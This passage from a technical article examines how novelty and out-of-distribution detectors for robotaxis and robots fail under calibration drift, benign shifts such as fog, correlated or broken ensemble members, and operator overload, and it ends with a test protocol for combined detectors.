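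Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars share ten operators, who take 30 seconds per request and so can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive each minute and the waits are short. Now suppose that in a blackout each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. The operators can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each car gets one answer every 50 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for the other 40, so about 800 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment.

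The cost rule above assumes that each alarm has a fixed cost, but the cost rises with the number of cars that request help at the same time. A shift that affects a whole city can make a low-cost fallback dangerous. Stopped cars also block each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that this happened with some robotaxis, and that it is hard to resolve if operators treat each car separately.

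The confirmation checks dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts. That could reduce confirmation requests. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), called for rules requiring backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure.

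A company can also withdraw the whole fleet before conditions change. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reports that Waymo paused all service in San Francisco before storms in November 2026, after its cars held up traffic during flooding the previous week. This avoids a backlog, but the company loses every trip, including those its cars could have completed safely.

### Alarms that people ignore

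An operator who receives mostly false alarms may stop responding to alarms. With the detector from the base-rate example, an operator who handles ten alarms per shift would see a real one about once every 11 shifts. If that operator ignored half of all alarms, the detector and operator together would catch 45% of OOD inputs instead of 90%.

A less sensitive detector can then be safer. The threshold in the second row of the cost table catches 83% of OOD inputs and raises fewer than half as many false alarms as the 1% threshold. If operators responded to 80% of its alarms but only 70% of those at the 1% threshold, switching to it would raise the share of OOD inputs that led to a response from 63% to about 67%. These response rates are invented, and engineers would have to measure the real ones with the people who will use the system.

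The Tempe crash shows that concern about false alarms can lead engineers to weaken the software's response, so that a correct warning has less effect even before a person can ignore it. The crash is not evidence that frequent alarms made the operator inattentive. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the car gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB criticised Uber for rarely checking recordings of its operators and for reducing the number in each car from two to one.

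### What a safety case requires

Monitors do not all have to meet the same false-alarm or detection rate. Hodge and colleagues explain that how people decide whether an autonomous system is safe enough depends on the field, the required level of safety and the applicable standards. They also quote an assessment that current safety practices and standards do not adequately address the challenges of autonomy.

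The most common approach is a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers work out how each learned component could contribute to a hazard and set safety requirements for it. People other than the developers must test the model against those requirements before deployment.

The argument must also remain valid during operation, so the system has to monitor whether it still meets its requirements and record any violations. Engineers must specify in advance what the system does immediately after an alert, how they will assess the alert's effects and how they will correct the problem. For a combined detector, this means testing the whole chain from the individual scores to the fallback, including the delay and the number of alarms that operators can handle at once.

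Regulation has been weaker than this. In its report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB noted that the United States had no federal safety standards for automated driving systems and that developers' safety self-assessments were voluntary. It recommended requiring these assessments for tests on public roads. After the San Francisco blackout, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was preparing rules on the safety, accountability and responsiveness of remote drivers.

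## How combined detectors fail when conditions change

A combined detector that passes its tests can fail months later because roads, weather, cameras and software change while its thresholds stay the same. If a harmless change raises all the detectors' scores at once, the combination can produce more false alarms than a single detector would.

### When the calibration expires

The guaranteed false-alarm rate holds only while new familiar inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set. A new season, a replacement camera or a move to another city can break this exchangeability. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) lists changes in operator behavior as another cause, and Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

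Suppose that a detector's scores on familiar images follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Autumn light then raises every score slightly, although the model still handles the images correctly. The detector now flags these shares of familiar images:

| Rate at calibration | After a rise of 0.5 | After a rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.8% |
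| 0.000028% | 0.00034% | 0.0032% |

A rise of one standard deviation multiplies false alarms by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. The factor is five at a 5% false alarm rate, but about 110 in the last row. At ten images a second, false alarms in that row increase from one flagged image per hundred hours to about one per hour.

Combining detectors can amplify the false alarms caused by a harmless change in conditions. If three independent detectors have a joint false-alarm rate of 5% and autumn light raises each score by 1, the any-member rule flags 34% of familiar images, the all-member rule 42% and averaging 53%, compared with 26% for a single detector. All three rules pool weak evidence from several detectors, including evidence produced by the change in light.

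Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested at night a threshold set on clear-day driving images. The threshold applies to the confidence of YOLOv8x, a network that draws boxes around objects, so it controls missed objects instead of novelty alarms, but it relies on the same exchangeability assumption. They set it to miss at most 20% of objects, using clear-day images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, but the network missed 28 to 36% at night.

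Recalibrating the thresholds on night images brought the miss rate back to the promised 20%, but did not make the network any better at night. With the new thresholds, it produced 43 to 117 wrong boxes per image.

The results were better on DAWN, a set of about a thousand traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each type of weather, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects and drew 1.6 to 6.2 wrong boxes per image. But choosing the right threshold requires identifying the weather, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not isolate fog.

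A threshold can stop working when conditions change, even without a change in AUROC. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applied uncertainty thresholds chosen for a LiDAR object detector in one condition to another condition. One uncertainty score was lower on the KITTI driving dataset than on the nuScenes dataset, so a threshold chosen on nuScenes was too high for KITTI. Another score kept its AUROC, and its threshold gave nearly the same operating point, but the performance target might still not be met because a larger share of the detections in the new condition was wrong.

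Thresholds that vary over a run, such as FAIL-Detect's, have the extra weakness of assuming that a new run has the same timing as the calibration runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because a shift in conditions can make a robot arm work faster or slower than it did during calibration.

### Reweighting the old calibration data

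If engineers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can give each calibration input a weight w(x), the density of such inputs now divided by their density at calibration. The conformal p-value of a new input x with score s becomes:

p = (w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration inputs with sᵢ ≥ s) / (w(x) + sum of all w(xᵢ))

Suppose a delivery robot's calibration set has 90 day images and 10 night images, but the robot now does half its work at night. Each day image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and each night image gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weights add up to 100, but the set gives only about as much precision as 36 equally weighted images, because the 10 night images carry half the weight.

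A night image that scores higher than every calibration image has a p-value of 5 / 105, or 4.8%, so a robot with a 1% false-alarm target could never raise an alarm at night. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) calls this resolution collapse. Randomizing the p-value can make it lower, but adds so much noise that the alarms become inconsistent.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states that reweighting also requires every kind of input that occurs now to have had some probability of occurring during calibration. Reweighting summer images therefore cannot correct for snow. In one example from the paper where the requirement held, weighting brought the share of false alarms among all alarms back under control at a 10% target.

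On real roads, the mix of driving situations can change within weeks. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) found more U-turns in some weeks of road tests, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road changes that made the test car slow down. Reweighting data from an earlier period to match two later periods gave performance estimates with errors of only 0.96% and 0.50%. Those estimates were averages over many situations, but an alarm threshold depends on a few extreme scores, so errors in the weights can affect it much more.

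Neither reweighting nor a new threshold can repair a score that no longer ranks inputs well. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a network that predicts from camera images whether a system will stay safe. The network's AUROC fell from 0.944 in normal conditions to 0.676 in the dark and 0.774 with blurred images. Standard ways of correcting its confidence also got worse under these shifts. A correction that used novelty scores had the lowest error, which suggests that besides raising alarms, novelty scores can indicate how far to trust another model's confidence.

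### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A detector can also recalibrate itself as it runs. Jadhav and colleagues' method, described earlier, does this after each successful run. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses the same rule for a monitor that never learns which of its alarms were right:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α)

Here q is the threshold, η is the step size, α is the target alarm rate, and eₜ is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise. The threshold rises after an alarm and falls after a quiet step. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, both changes are the same size as in Jadhav and colleagues' method. The long-run alarm rate therefore returns to 10% after any lasting change of limited size, including a fault.

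Adding up the threshold updates shows that the number of alarms beyond the target equals the threshold's total movement divided by η, so a fault leaves little evidence. A fault that permanently raises the scores by 4 standard deviations causes about 4 / 0.05 = 80 extra alarms, however long it lasts. A gradual fault is harder to notice. If it raises the scores by c at each step, the alarm rate settles at α + c/η. With c = 0.002, the rate is 14%, even after the scores have risen by 8 standard deviations.

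In Atarmla's simulation, the alarm rate peaked at 26% after a sudden rise of 4 standard deviations, then returned to normal. During a gradual rise of 8 standard deviations, the alarm rate never exceeded 14%.

He also proves a limit on every decision rule. Suppose engineers require a monitor to tolerate any harmless drift of up to v per step. If a fault raises the scores by 2v per step while harmless drift lowers them by v, the scores are exactly the same as they would be under a harmless rise of v. A rule that uses only the scores cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot flag the fault more often than its false-alarm limit allows. This is a worst case, and the paper contains no robot data, but the arithmetic holds for any score.

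Recalibrating a novelty detector on images from a new city would restore its promised false-alarm rate, but could hide a higher collision rate there. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers trained the model SparseDrive only on data from Boston, where its collision rate was 0.01%. In three districts of Singapore, the rate was 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51%, which is 10 to 51 times as high. Recalibrating a detector on Singapore images would not change those rates. Adapting the driving model lowered them to 0.06%, 0.25% and 0.47%, all still above the Boston rate.

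A few bad examples in the new calibration data may do little harm. In *SPARC* (2026), a study of industrial inspection, recalibration still improved the detection of defective items when three of the eight calibration images showed defects, although it took fewer defective images to make locating the defects worse. But a gradual fault affects every new image, so there may be no majority of fault-free images to learn from.

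Another option is to include expected changes in the training and calibration data. *SAFECAST* (2026) does this for a robot-arm failure detector, using deliberately altered runs as well as ordinary ones. This improved detection in simulation and on a real arm, but it does not restore the formal guarantee, and performance may still drop under changes unlike those in the data.

It is probably safest to recalibrate deliberately, on runs whose outcomes a person has checked, and to keep the old threshold for comparison. Engineers can also limit how far the threshold may move before someone investigates. In Atarmla's simulation, the alarm rate did not reveal the gradual fault, but the threshold rose as the fault grew. The scores cannot show whether the cause is harmless, so the investigator needs other evidence, such as camera checks or the number of times a driver had to intervene.

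### Alarms in fog, silence on new objects

A car should keep working in light fog but raise an alarm for a kind of object that was not in its training data. Many detectors come closer to doing the opposite, because they measure both changes with a single novelty score. Fog alters every pixel, whereas a new object that resembles a known one may barely alter the features.

A hypothetical detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1. Familiar objects score 0 on average in clear weather and 1.5 in fog, and new objects score 1. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms in clear weather, the detector flags 44% of familiar objects in fog but only 26% of new objects.

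The AUROC for distinguishing new objects from familiar images is 0.76 when the familiar images are clear and 0.56 when half of them are foggy. Recalibrating on the half-foggy mix brings false alarms back to 5% but lowers the detection rate for new objects to 3.6%, so the detector would flag new objects less often than familiar ones.

Researchers call this kind of test full-spectrum detection. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a later edition of the benchmark, familiar classes still count as familiar when their appearance changes, and the detector should flag only new classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that earlier methods were almost perfect on a classic test with handwritten digits but did much worse once the familiar data included altered images. A score that used only low-level image statistics also came close to perfect on the classic test, so a detector could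 pass that test without recognising what the images showed.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reached a similar result with larger photographs. Every detector it tested responded to covariate shift, and they appear to have given higher novelty scores to corrupted pictures of known classes than to pictures of new classes.

Evidence from driving scenes supports the same conclusion but is less conclusive. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) applied the Mahalanobis distance to four driving datasets. A foreign dataset could look unfamiliar as a whole, but single images remained hard to classify. The datasets also differed in sensors, scenes and image quality, so part of the distance may reflect the camera rather than anything that affects driving.

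Other driving benchmarks test whether a detector can mark the parts of a street scene that belong to an unexpected object. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) surveys several, including LostAndFound, RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes. High scores on these benchmarks would be good evidence that a detector misses few unexpected objects. To measure its false alarms, engineers would have to run it with the same threshold on ordinary drives in fog and darkness.

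### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues, who gave the cat-and-dog classifier example, argue that no better scoring formula can determine from a classifier's features or logits whether an input comes from another distribution.

They tested the argument by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images. This gave it an unfair advantage, because it had examples of what it needed to detect. Even so, it could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets. Its remaining error, still over 5% for the largest network they tried, is a limit for any detector that uses the same features.

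Irrelevant features cause another part of the error. When the researchers kept only the directions that best separated a particular OOD set from ImageNet, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set worsened detection of other sets, so an engineer could not have chosen them beforehand.

With thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images, scores based on logits missed over 60% of OOD images on average across 14 networks. Familiar photographs with several possible labels also received high novelty scores, and the scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

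The paper also tests several common remedies:

- Adding the standardized softmax score and Mahalanobis distance helped some networks detect textures, but gave no clear advantage on the other OOD sets.
- Training a classifier to be uncertain about sample OOD images improved the detection of most new classes. It also cut accuracy on altered familiar images by more than 10%, which would be a bad exchange for a car that must drive in rain.
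- Adding an "other" class worked for new objects that resembled the examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.
- A Bayesian uncertainty score became less useful as the training set grew, because the network became more certain of its parameters.

The argument that a classifier's own features cannot reveal every shift is convincing. Such detectors can still be useful for the shifts they do catch, and the experiments tested this limit only on detectors that share one network's features. A detector with a separate encoder or another sensor can use information that the classifier has discarded. The experiments also used mostly ordinary photographs, so the size of these errors on a robot's camera remains uncertain.

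Li and colleagues advise engineers to decide first whether they want the model to handle a change or to flag it. For a car, this favours training the perception network on mild fog and darkness, and raising alarms only in conditions that remain unsafe. Engineers can also use separate detectors, thresholds and fallbacks for blurred cameras and unknown objects, so that raising a threshold for fog does not suppress alarms about unknown objects.

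### Members that share features

Two detectors with different formulas can fail together if they use the same features. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, tried to reduce this overlap by splitting a network's feature vector z into two parts. Let w be the weights with which the classifier calculates the logit of the predicted class. Then:

z∥ = (z·w / ‖w‖²) w and z⊥ = z − z∥

The logit of the predicted class depends only on the parallel part z∥, not on the perpendicular part z⊥. For example, if w = (1, 0), the feature vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) both give a logit of 3, even though their perpendicular parts, (0, 4) and (0, −4), point in opposite directions.

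CORE calculates the average direction of z⊥ for each class in the training data and measures how closely a new image's z⊥ matches it. It then standardizes this membership score and the energy score and adds them together.

Yang and colleagues compared the correlation between the two signals in CORE with that in two other combinations, NNGuide and ComboOOD:

| Combination | Signals | Correlation |
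|---|---|---|
| CORE | Energy and membership | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| NNGuide | Energy and nearest neighbours | 0.75 |
| ComboOOD | Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours | −0.06 |

NNGuide's nearest-neighbour signal largely repeats information already in the energy score. ComboOOD's two scores had a low correlation on one network because its Mahalanobis distance contributed only noise, with an AUROC of 0.50. On a vision transformer, its nearest-neighbour score was the weak one, with an AUROC of 0.36. A low correlation is therefore a good sign only if each score can detect something on its own.

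CORE's average AUROC over five combinations of network and familiar data was 0.849, compared with 0.836 for MDS++, the best single score. CORE's two signals scored 0.806 and 0.813 separately. Their sum beat the better of the two in all five settings, by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points, so the signals complement each other on these image benchmarks.

How CORE compares with ComboOOD depends heavily on the amount of calibration data. On the vision transformer, ComboOOD's AUROC was 0.712 with about 1% of the training images and 0.837 with all of them, close to CORE's 0.851. On a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100, ComboOOD reached 0.877, well above CORE's 0.821. CORE's main advantages are that it needs little data and avoids very poor results.

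Yang and colleagues also claim more independence than their method provides. Perpendicular vectors can still vary together from image to image, as the correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 show. The energy score uses the logits of all classes, so it can still depend on z⊥ through the other classes' weights. The paper describes the sum as an any-member rule, but a very familiar score from one signal can cancel an unfamiliar score from the other.

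*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) also combines signals from one network: energy, how sensitive the network's decision is to small changes in its features, and how stable its predictions are when the image is flipped or cropped. The tests used images altered to fool the classifier. Several established scores fell close to chance on at least one of four networks, and the network differed from score to score. The combination had the best average AUROC on all four. However, the attacks did not target the detector, and an attacker who knew all three signals might defeat them together.

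Signals from one network can be worth combining, but at least one detector should have its own encoder, or better still its own sensor. A second encoder can preserve features that the first one discards, but it does not help if both receive images from the same dirty camera.

### A weak or broken member

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studied an ensemble whose members were weak or stopped working. The system detects AI-generated images, but a robotics team might combine scores in the same way. Three detectors produce five scores, three of which come from versions of one detector, AIDE. A set of decision trees, trained on a separate collection of images, turns the scores into a probability that the image is AI-generated.

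On 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them generated, the best single member of the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.996, and the whole ensemble had 0.990. At the standard threshold, both classified 94.7% of the pictures correctly. The best member had an unusual advantage because its training images came from the same family of generators as the test images.

When the researchers refitted the trees on labelled faces from the test collection, the ensemble's AUROC on held-out faces rose to 0.9985, higher than any member's. The ensemble had done worse earlier because its weights came from other data, not because it included weak members. A robot's engineers cannot refit a combined detector this way until they have labelled examples of the new conditions.

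Neither figure is strong evidence about generated images in general. The real and generated faces had different JPEG compression settings, so a program could separate them from the file headers alone. On 80 screenshots, AUROC fell to 0.456 for the ensemble's best member and 0.411 for the full ensemble. With so few images, neither result differs reliably from chance.

The failures caused by missing scores apply more directly to robots. When Singh and colleagues gave the system a single-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing. The remaining detector gave a 1.9% probability that the image was AI-generated, but the ensemble gave 99.85%. For a strip of 4,096 by 3 pixels, only two detectors gave scores, 28% and 22%, but the ensemble gave 99.91%.

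The training data had no missing scores, so the trees sent missing scores down arbitrary branches. When all five scores were missing, the trees gave a probability of 99.95%. Replacing the missing scores with zeros would have been just as bad, giving a probability of 0.06%.

AIDE's three scores were lost together in both cases because all its versions prepare images with the same code. Tests that delete scores independently at random would underestimate this danger. A software fault on one type of computer also made all three AIDE scores invalid for every image, but the system still reported a verdict as if all five scores had contributed.

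Singh and colleagues propose a quorum rule. If at least two different kinds of detector are working, the system averages their scores. Otherwise it gives no verdict. The rule would have given no verdict for the single pixel and a probability of 25% for the strip. They checked it on only these two cases, but it is simple enough to inspect. In a robot, a missing quorum should trigger the fallback, because the lack of a verdict would otherwise look the same as a familiar input.

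How much damage a broken member does also depends on the combination rule. Suppose that three independent detectors have a joint false-alarm rate of 5%, and one of them gets stuck:

| Rule | All working | One never raises an alarm | One always raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-member | 5% | 3.4% | 100% |
| Majority | 5% | 1.8% | 25% |
| All-member | 5% | 0% | 14% |

With the any-member rule, a member stuck on alarm makes the monitor useless, but people will notice at once. A member that never raises an alarm is harder to notice with the all-member rule, because it disables the whole monitor and the only symptom is an absence of alarms. An engineer who watches only the false-alarm rate would see an improvement. Each member therefore needs its own health check, such as a test image with a known score.

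### A test protocol

A test of a combined detector should include all four problems: expired thresholds, benign shifts, shared weaknesses and broken members. The following procedure would do so:

1. **Define the errors.** The engineers state whether the detector should flag unfamiliar inputs, model errors or task failures. They list the benign shifts that the robot must handle without an alarm.
2. **Hold out whole kinds of shift.** If the designers used fog to choose members or weights, the test needs something else, such as glare or a loose camera. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out families of anomalies because designers can otherwise fit their detectors to a published test set. Separate drives, days and places should supply the design, calibration and test data.
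3. **Fix the threshold.** The engineers choose the members, the rule, the weights and any time window, set the threshold on familiar calibration data, and record all of these before anyone sees the test results.
4. **Report both error rates at that threshold.** They give the false-alarm rate for ordinary familiar drives and for each benign shift, and the missed-detection rate for each harmful one. An average over all shifts could hide a blind spot. They also report the delay before each correct alarm and the number of false alarms per hour or task.
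5. **Remove one member at a time.** They recalibrate each smaller combination to the same false-alarm rate on familiar data, and compare it with the full combination and with every member alone. Without recalibration, removing a member from an any-member rule would always appear to reduce false alarms.
6. **Break one member at a time.** This time they leave the threshold alone. They make a member crash, freeze or return its highest score, and then do the same to all members that share code, a network or a sensor.
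7. **Repeat the test later.** After a change of season, camera or city, they measure both error rates with the old threshold and again after recalibration. If recalibration lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the missed-detection rate, the detector needs more than a new threshold.

The test also needs enough drives. With 100 familiar drives and a false-alarm rate of 5% per drive, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rise to 13% but not a rise to 7%.
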